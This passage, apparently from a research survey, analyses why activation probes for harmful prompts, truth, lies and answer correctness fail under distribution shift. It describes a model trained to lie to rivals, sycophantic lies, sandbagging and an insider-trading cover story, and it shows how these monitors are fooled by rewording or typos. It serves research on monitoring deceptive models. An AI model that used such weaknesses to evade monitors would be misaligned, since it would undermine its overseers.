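In another test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content in each malicious prompt but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts misclassified most of these cleaned versions as malicious, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. Some of these errors may have occurred because the cleaned prompts are odd sentences. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to remove their typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%.

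The rewording result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that classified every unfamiliar prompt as benign would also score 100%. The test lacked reworded prompts that were still harmful. The out-of-distribution tests partly fill this gap with AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests in wording the probes had not seen. The probes missed most of these requests. Across the experiments, the probes flagged familiar wording whether or not it was harmful, and usually did not flag unfamiliar wording.

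Individual words also affected the probes, which gave false positives on 40% to 80% of benign prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

To test whether the problem was specific to the SVM, Wang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units on activations from Gemma-3-4B. All three classifiers scored 99.0% in-distribution but only about 23% to 30% on the cleaned prompts. On the reworded prompts, the MLP scored 90.2% and the SVM 82.7%. Changing the layer didn't solve the problem either, as probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected only 23% to 46% of the AdvBench prompts.

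The models did far better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was safe. Three of them classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly, and at least 99.8% of the benign prompts in Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not use this understanding. But the text did not include the safety question when the probes read the activations, so the models may not yet have computed the answer. The direct test also left out the cleaned prompts, on which the models might have made the same mistakes as the probes.

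### Is the fault inherent to probing?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because the three classifiers scored similarly. The experiment cannot support this conclusion, because all three were trained on the same confounded data. If wording and harm coincide in the training set, no classifier can learn from the labels which one to detect. Testing the claim requires keeping the kind of probe fixed and changing the data.

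von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came close to such a test with truth and lie-detection probes. All their probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data. They built three test sets in which truth runs against another property: how likely the model is to give the answer, whether the answer agrees with the beliefs of a character the model is playing, and whether it complies with an instruction. In the compliance set, for example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detects compliance will prefer the wrong answer.

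On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.032 and 0.393 on the compliance set. The remaining probe scored 0.956 on that set but ranked every pair in the character-belief set the wrong way round. A new linear probe from von Klinski and colleagues scored 1.000 on all three sets.

The new probe differs from its closest predecessor only in its training data, which cover one more topic and include questions for which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. Each of these questions appears with both the true and the false answer, and answers are always labeled by whether they are true. The predecessor scored 0.105 on the compliance set.

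A perfect score there is partly expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the new examples to separate truth from compliance and likelihood. Their tests with characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician resemble the training data less closely. When true and false answers both appeared under the same character's system prompt, the new probe scored 0.976, its predecessor 0.885, and two of the other probes about 0.33. Better data therefore improved a linear probe considerably, which is evidence against the claim that probing itself is at fault.

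The evidence for malicious prompts is similar but weaker. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on many datasets at once and tested them on a dataset left out of training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91 when they added a short instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign and read the activation at the end of that instruction. AUROC measures ranking, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the accuracies in Wang and colleagues' tests.

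Across datasets, an instruction to sort requests into classes named only "A" and "B" helped about as much as one that named malice. David and Fomin therefore conclude only that asking for a classification makes the activations easier to separate in a way that transfers to new datasets, and don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

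*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show that training labels can make a probe score far below chance, a result that is easy to misread as evidence that the model has hidden what it knows. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe cannot succeed by predicting a particular letter.

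In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer, so a probe trained only on these conversations gets the same labels for both. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. At the final layer, a linear truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 in rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which fits its training labels as well as the truth does. The low AUROC for truth therefore does not show that the model no longer represents the truth.

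A second linear probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 for truth on the same rival conversations, so the true bit was still linearly decodable. The true bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, and a linear probe cannot compute XOR from those two bits alone. The network must therefore also make the true bit available in some other form.

The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, roughly 700 against 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which the operator of a monitor may not have before catching a model deceiving someone.

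Aliasing doesn't determine which of the two properties a probe will follow. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes trained on allies in those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In the models where the final-layer probe scored far below chance, probes trained on the same ally conversations reached 1.000 at earlier layers. Which property a probe followed depended on which was easier to read at that layer, just as it depends on the relative strength of $c$ and $s$ in the two-feature example.

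Since the prompt states the bit, a probe might just be decoding a copy of it. In a variant of the game, the model has to compute the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas the stated bit was decodable by layer 4. In this variant, then, the probe seems to decode something the model computed. But Jayabahu could not train a reliably deceptive model on the variant, so the main result remains untested there.

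### A changed probe or changed activations?

Researchers often compare models or prompts by training a new probe for each condition. If the scores differ, the activations may have changed, or the probes may have learned different properties. Jayabahu separated these explanations with a frozen probe, trained once in a reference condition and then applied to the others.

The test used 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals. Each new probe was trained on the ally conversations for one prompt. In rival conversations, these probes had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000. A probe trained on one reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. Both used the same activations, so the difference came from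 the probes.

A frozen probe can mislead in the opposite direction. Jayabahu took a probe trained on stated bits and applied it to the game with the queues, where its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. New mixed probes reached 1.000 on that game by layer 24. In this case the information was present, but not along the direction that the frozen probe reads. Reporting both scores helps to distinguish the cases:

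| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls | Training found a different property |
| Falls | Stays high | The information is now in a different direction |
| Falls | Falls | Undecided: the information may be harder to read or absent, or both probes may follow the wrong property |

### Hallucination detectors that recognise the task

Spurious features can also come from the way a benchmark combines its parts. RAGTruth contains responses that language models wrote from supplied documents, and human annotators marked the passages that the documents do not support. It covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators found unsupported content in 86% of Llama-2-7B's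 data-to-text responses, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a classifier that ignores the response and predicts a hallucination for every data-to-text task and for no other. Its AUROC was 0.712, while three published detectors that use the model's internal states scored between 0.70 and 0.75. The token-level version of the best of these, ReDeEP, scored 0.732 on the whole dataset, but only 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text. Most of its overall score therefore came from distinguishing the tasks.

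A probe can do this easily because the data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's final layer recognised these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. The same group then applied detectors trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The AUROC was 0.51 for logistic regression, 0.50 for a random forest (which is non-linear), and 0.55 for an MLP-based detector.

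Newer results show that a probe can detect more than the type of task. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of a separate language model that read the documents, the question and the finished response. With four different models as readers, AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 within individual tasks, where the type of task cannot help the probe, and from 0.879 to 0.894 for all tasks together. The probe had training examples from all three tasks, so these numbers don't measure how it would perform on a new one.

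*PARALLAX* (2026) points out a confound in three other popular benchmarks. HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA show the model a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt, so the label correlates with differences in the answers' wording. A detector can learn these differences without measuring the model's uncertainty.

### Test cases in which the candidates disagree

To find out what a probe detects, a researcher must first list the properties it might detect, then test it on cases where those properties predict different answers. For a truth probe, the candidates include compliance, the likelihood of the answer, the prescribed answer and, if people supplied the labels, what those people believe. Simple classifiers given only the words, the length or the task type can reveal others.

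The next step is to collect cases for every combination of the concept with each candidate, and to report accuracy separately for each combination, because an average can hide the problem. If the concept and a spurious feature disagree in 2% of test cases, a probe that follows only the spurious feature still scores 98%. There also need to be enough cases of disagreement, since an accuracy near 50% on 100 cases has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

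*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applied this design to probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The rival candidate was the model's own judgement, which Lu obtained by asking the model afterwards whether it believed its answer. The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu used the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers as the probe's direction, and tested how it transferred between mathematics and questions about films. In all eight tests, on four models, the probe ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones in 57% to 87% of pairs.

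Separating the labels did not solve this problem. Lu also estimated a correctness direction that gave equal weight to all four combinations of correctness and self-judgement. In the other subject, its AUROC for correctness was still only 0.167 to 0.441 on cases where correctness and self-judgement disagreed. The correctness direction may overlap with the self-judgement direction, or the models may not have computed the right answer in a form that a linear direction can capture. Lu tested only directions computed from averages, so a trained linear or non-linear probe might do better.

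Passing such tests rules out only the candidate properties they include. On Gemma 4 31B, von Klinski and colleagues tested an earlier probe that was almost perfect on all three of their sets, for likelihood, character belief and compliance. But its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same character's system prompt, and nobody has yet identified the property it was tracking.

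## How a concept's representation changes between contexts

A probe can fail on new data even when its training labels identify the concept unambiguously, because the network may represent that concept differently in different contexts. For example, it may represent the truth of a short statement about a city along one direction and the correctness of an answer to an arithmetic problem along another. A probe that reads only the first direction, even perfectly, then can't tell whether the arithmetic answer is correct. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for truth, and they disagree about whether a model has one truth direction, many, or a mixture.

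### The case for a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements on any topic. They trained linear probes on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish words. The two kinds of statement share little wording, so surface features are unlikely to explain this accuracy.

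The probes were not just detecting probable text either. The most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes to recognise probable text, those probes did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets.

But the truth directions for different datasets did not always match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in the early layers, at right angles further up, and the same in later layers.

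Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two truth directions. They approximated the activation of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses when the statement contains a "not".

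Suppose the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ are at right angles and have lengths $g$ and $k$. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a negated statement is then $\tau(g^2 - k^2)$, apart from a constant. The probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones if $g$ is larger than $k$, is at chance if they are equal, and ranks false ones above true ones if $k$ is larger. If $g$ grows relative to $k$ across layers, this would produce the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw. It would also explain why the city probes of Poulis and colleagues reversed on negated statements in the earlier layers but not in the middle ones.

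Training on both plain and negated statements allows $t_G$ to be estimated separately. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and it also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues tested a classifier built on $t_G$ on role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent who hides a termite problem from a buyer. Though trained only on simple statements, it classified 93.8% of the model's replies correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. These figures cover 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies, and exclude ambiguous ones, which a deployed lie detector would also have to judge.

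Even with both $t_G$ and $t_P$ deleted from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. This complicates the idea of a single truth direction, because it shows that the model also has a signal that correlates with truth only in statements about cities.

### Transfer across tasks

In the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw (2024) tested transfer on more varied material, using 18 datasets that included film reviews, news stories and science exams. There was one linear probe for each combination of eight training methods, 18 training sets and 10 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, or 1,440 in total. Each probe was scored by recovered accuracy, which is its accuracy on a dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80%.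 The best one, trained to recognise the right category for encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average.

This is good transfer for probes trained on only 400 questions each, though the measure can overstate it. If the best probe trained on a dataset reaches 95%, then 80% recovery means an accuracy of 76%. But if the best probe reaches only 60% on a two-way choice, guessing gets 50% and so recovers 83%. A commenter raised this problem, and mishajw replied that the reference accuracies, which the post had not included, looked sensible. Most of the tests also compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. This cancels any shift common to both answers, which a monitor usually can't do because it has only one answer to score.

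Probes transferred less well when models wrote their own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) gave three models questions from seven datasets and had another language model mark the answers. They then trained linear probes to predict the marks from the activation at the end of each answer. The probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between general-knowledge questions and questions about biology or mathematics.

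Even probes trained on six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Azizian and colleagues then used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes' directions, but this also fell short. They also tried 16 small neural networks with a gate that chose among them for each input, but these did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. They conclude that models probably have several truth geometries that cannot be reconciled.

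They base part of their argument on the angles between probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So two probes could have a cosine well below 0.5 and still overlap far more than random directions do. The failed transfers are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how one measures an angle.

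The two sides also used different labels. Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth the models very likely knew. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may not have computed the right answer, so a probe for whether an answer is correct may rely on signs of difficulty or uncertainty. If those signs differ between mathematics and general knowledge, the probe will not transfer, even if the model represents known truths the same way in both domains.

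### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions, so it can transfer badly even if a general direction exists.

In tests on Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others, but two further datasets were much harder.

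One of these contained sycophantic lies. The team asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message in which an expert named a preferred answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert, the reply counted as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement.

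In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the instruction and counted as a lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both harder datasets.

The two low scores mean different things. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that detected literal truth perfectly would score 0, because the labels are reversed. A score of 0.55 therefore shows that the probes were not simply detecting literal truth, but it is not a failure to find truth. The sycophancy result is more worrying for lie detection, because in that test the model contradicts the answer it gave without pressure.

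A single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists, but there is another possible explanation. Suppose one domain stores truth in the first coordinate and leaves the second at zero, while another does the reverse. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ classifies both perfectly, even though the domains share no signal. The results of Azizian and colleagues fit this explanation. One probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, and only slightly worse than the separate probes.

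A probe that only sums separate signals from its training domains cannot work in a new domain, so the transfer among the five ordinary kinds of truth is good evidence that they share a signal. For sycophantic lies, joint training could have succeeded either by finding a shared signal or by summing separate ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, because adding the general direction to a model's activations slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while adding most of the specific directions slightly strengthened it.

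The evidence for domain-specific directions comes from training a probe on all domains, deleting its direction, and repeating the process on what remains. The first five directions found this way were accurate across all domains. After further deletions, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate there but close to chance in every other domain, much like the leftover signal for cities.

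They also propose a better measure of the angle between two probes. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which activations barely vary. Their version weights the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

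Two probes with weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. But if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.01, their weighted cosine is 0.995 and they give almost identical scores. Two probes may therefore agree in practice even when their ordinary cosine is low.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right there, so any probe that agrees with it must be accurate too. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled data from the new domain, so it describes transfer rather than predicting it.

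Further training can also change the directions. Probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the version trained as a chatbot. A probe that works on one version of a model therefore needs to be retested on the next.

### Changes within a conversation

A probe's scores can reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. Afterwards, the probe scored the false answers to new questions above the true ones.

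The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual truth, to its training data. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about chakras it again ranked false answers above true ones. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

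Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. In a script where two chatbots argued over whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. These results fit this explanation, but they don't show that the model no longer represents the facts. The new probe may still have detected which answer suits the role rather than which is true, since opposite day is only one way to separate the two. Training another probe on activations from the conversation would show whether the facts were still readable along a different direction.

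Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, describes a similar case in which a probe seems to follow the model's commitment to an answer. Tran trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, and then froze the probe. When the user asked the model to answer again, the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. An MLP probe showed the same pattern. However, on questions held out of the probe's training, the effect did not appear in four of the other models, so it may be limited to a few models.

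Adding a document to the prompt can also change how a model represents truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the difference between a model's activations for true and false responses to the same statement, once with a relevant document in the prompt and once without. In four models, the two difference vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers, though the angle between them never reached zero. The angle was larger when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed.

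These angles probably exaggerate how far a shared truth direction moves, because Adarsh and colleagues measured them one statement at a time. Suppose each difference vector is the sum of the same truth vector and an equally long vector that depends on the text, and these text-dependent vectors are at right angles to the truth vector and to each other. The angle between any two difference vectors is then 60 degrees, even though the truth direction has not moved.

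### When true and false become harder to separate

The experiments above mostly apply an already trained probe to new data, so a low score could be due to the probe or the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this ambiguity by training and testing each probe on the same kind of altered text. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

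On Llama 3.1 8B, linear and non-linear probes both had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. As perplexity rose, their scores fell at nearly the same rate, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46, so the non-linear probe's more flexible boundary did not help. When the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true, the model's performance fell faster, with a slope of −0.64.

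Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training data. But the injectivity theorem implies that some decoder can still recover the truth of a misspelled statement if a reader could. The models may have failed to compute the meaning of the altered statements, which would explain why their direct answers also got worse. Heavy corruption can also destroy the word that makes a statement true or false, and machine translation can change the statement's meaning.

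Negation was the exception. A non-linear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as one trained on the original statements. Truth could therefore still be decoded from the activations, and earlier probes failed on statements containing "not" because they had learned the wrong direction.

### A shared signal that ordinary training misses

If a probe trained on a new domain works there and the old probe doesn't, we still don't know whether the two domains share a signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a shared signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their source data was role-play scenarios with honest and deceptive replies. They tested on two other datasets about a stock trader who conceals the use of an insider tip, and one about sandbagging, or deliberately performing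 badly.

The experiment described each activation by its first 100 principal components, which are orthogonal directions chosen in order so that each accounts for as much of the remaining variation in the source data as possible. A search then added one component at a time, always the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples. At every step, the probe's weights came from the source data alone. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the final score came from held-out target examples.

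| AUROC | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source probe, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source probe, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Source probe, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Probe trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the third dataset, where the trader confirms the false story, the ordinary source probe already scored 0.874.

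A probe trained on role-play detects other kinds of deception almost as well as one trained on them directly, if it uses the right components. The ordinary source probe relied most on other components, and a probe limited to those transferred no better than the original.

The second row of the table overstates what anyone could achieve in practice, because the search needs labelled examples of the deception it is supposed to catch. It may also overstate how much signal the domains share. Suppose 20 components carry information about sandbagging but none about role-play. Training on role-play data would give them small weights with arbitrary signs. About ten of those signs would be right for sandbagging by luck, and the search would keep those ten components. Testing on held-out sandbagging examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same signs would work on them too. Repeating the search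 after shuffling the role-play labels would show how large the effect is.

The method in the third row avoids this problem. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the source examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, then asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components with the best ratings and used no target data. This closed 78% of the gap to the labelled search for the insider-trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging. These results are good evidence that role-play and the insider-trading report share a signal, and weaker evidence that role-play and sandbagging do.

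A signal shared by two domains may not extend to a third. Only five components were selected for more than one target, so the experiment does not show that a single deception direction covers every case.

### Telling three cases apart

A probe trained on source data can fail on target data for three reasons. First, the target activations may not contain the concept in a form that this kind of probe can read. The information is almost always still there, so "unreadable" means unreadable for a given kind of probe and amount of data. Second, the concept may be readable but lie along a different direction. Third, the two datasets may share a direction, but the probe learned a different one that works only on the source.

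Two tests separate the possibilities:

1. Train a new probe of the same kind on labelled target data and test it on held-out target examples. If it stays near chance despite plenty of data, the concept is unreadable.
2. If the new probe succeeds, search for components as Yoo and Skapars did, with weights learned only from the source. Run the same search with shuffled source labels. If the real labels do clearly better, there is a shared signal that the original probe missed. If they don't, the direction has probably moved.

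Activations with two coordinates show why both tests are necessary. Let $t$ be 1 for true and −1 for false:

| | Unreadable | Direction moved | Poor choice of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source activation | $(t, 0)$ | $(t, 0)$ | $(t, 3t)$ |
| Target activation | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, t)$ | $(t, -3t)$ |
| Source probe on target | Chance | Chance | Always wrong |
| New probe trained on target | Chance | Perfect | Perfect |
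| One probe trained on both, tested on target | Chance | Perfect | Perfect |
| Source weights on the best single coordinate | Chance | Chance | Perfect |

Training one probe on both datasets, as Ying and colleagues did, gives the same result in the middle and right-hand columns, but the final row distinguishes them. In the middle column, a probe trained on the source data gives the second coordinate no weight, so no choice of coordinates helps. In the right-hand column, dropping the second coordinate leaves a probe that works on both datasets.

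Negation fits the right-hand column, since a new probe succeeds on negated statements and $t_G$ works on both affirmative and negated ones. Jayabahu's frozen and retrained probes, which gave opposite rankings on identical activations, also fit that column. Heavy typing errors look more like the left-hand column. The mathematics and general-knowledge tasks look most like the middle column, because a new probe works on each task and no combination of the other tasks' directions matches it. However, nobody has run the second test on those tasks, or the first test on the conversations about chakras.

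When a probe fails in a new context, the remedy depends on the cause. If training produced a poor direction, more varied source data can correct it, as adding negated statements did for truth probes. If the concept's direction is different in the new context, the probe needs labelled examples from that context. If the probe cannot read the concept at the chosen layer, more labels may not help, but it may help to read a different layer, try another kind of probe, or prompt the model to consider the question before reading its activations.

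## Do non-linear probes hold up better under shift?

Linear and non-linear probes trained on the same activations from the same examples usually do about equally well on out-of-distribution data. The main exception is a modest advantage for non-linear probes trained on about 69,000 prompts. Some published gaps are far larger, but the probes in those comparisons also used different tokens, which accounts for most of the difference.

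### ProbeDrift

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 correctness probes to find out which design choices matter under shift. Their framework, ProbeDrift, always uses 1,800 training examples and changes only their source. A separate model scores each answer's correctness between 0 and 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

Because correctness here is a matter of degree, the team measures the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of AUROC. To compute it, rank the answers by the probe's uncertainty, discard them one at a time from the most uncertain down, and record the average correctness of those that remain. The formula compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer:

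$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, and the probe discards a wrong one, then a right one, then a wrong one. The average correctness of the remaining answers goes 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 1, with a mean of 0.667. The oracle's sequence is 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.792, and random discarding averages 0.5. The PRR is therefore 0.167/0.292, or 0.57.

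The most robust of the plain probes was an MLP with three hidden layers, which reads the average activation of the answer's tokens in the middle layer. The table sets its scores on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B beside those of an untrained baseline:

| Source of the training examples | MLP probe | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 |
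| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The baseline ranks answers by the probability the model gave them. It uses no training data, so its score is the same in every row. The probe beats it only in-distribution. On longer answers, the baseline is at chance (−0.01), and the probe's score falls from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12.

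To isolate the effect of the probe's form, Stacey and colleagues trained several kinds on the same averaged middle-layer activations, from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Probe | In-distribution | Mixture of other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| MLP, four hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
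| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, solved exactly | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, solved exactly on principal components | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Compared with the linear probe trained by gradient descent, the smaller MLP scores 0.06 higher in-distribution, 0.05 higher on the mixture and 0.01 lower on a different task. In tests on Llama alone, the MLP's scores under shift had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 across random seeds, so these differences are too small to show which probe is better.

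Stacey and colleagues warn that linear probes can be less robust, but this applies to probes fitted by solving the least-squares equations exactly. Such a probe has over 3,500 weights and only 1,800 training examples, so it can fit even the noise in the training scores. Restricting it to a few principal components recovers most of the lost performance, which suggests that the problem is overfitting rather than the linear boundary.

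The choice of layer and tokens mattered much more than the architecture, though it had little effect on in-distribution scores. Across six models, moving the MLP from the middle layer to the last lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.55 in-distribution and from 0.20 to 0.05 on a different task. Using only the answer's last token instead of the average over all its tokens lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.57 in-distribution and from 0.20 to 0.08 on the different task.

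### When only the boundary changes

Typing errors provide another controlled comparison. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. A linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read at the final token of the user's message, caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. This fell to 85.4% after the team added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, several of them near its end.

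With typos in the input, an MLP probe on the same token lost 12.5 percentage points, and the linear probe lost 12.0. The typos had moved the activation, and the MLP's more flexible boundary did not compensate. In separate measurements, a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Wang and colleagues' linear and MLP probes for malicious prompts also both failed when the wording changed.

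Polynomial probes have done better. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations of all tokens into one vector $z$ and compute

$$s = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k.$$

Each term in the double sum projects the activation onto a learned direction $u_{k,r}$ and raises the result to the power $k$. The squares can represent products of features, since $(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$. Training starts with an ordinary linear probe, freezes it, and then adds one degree at a time. A monitor can therefore stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the higher-degree terms only for uncertain cases.

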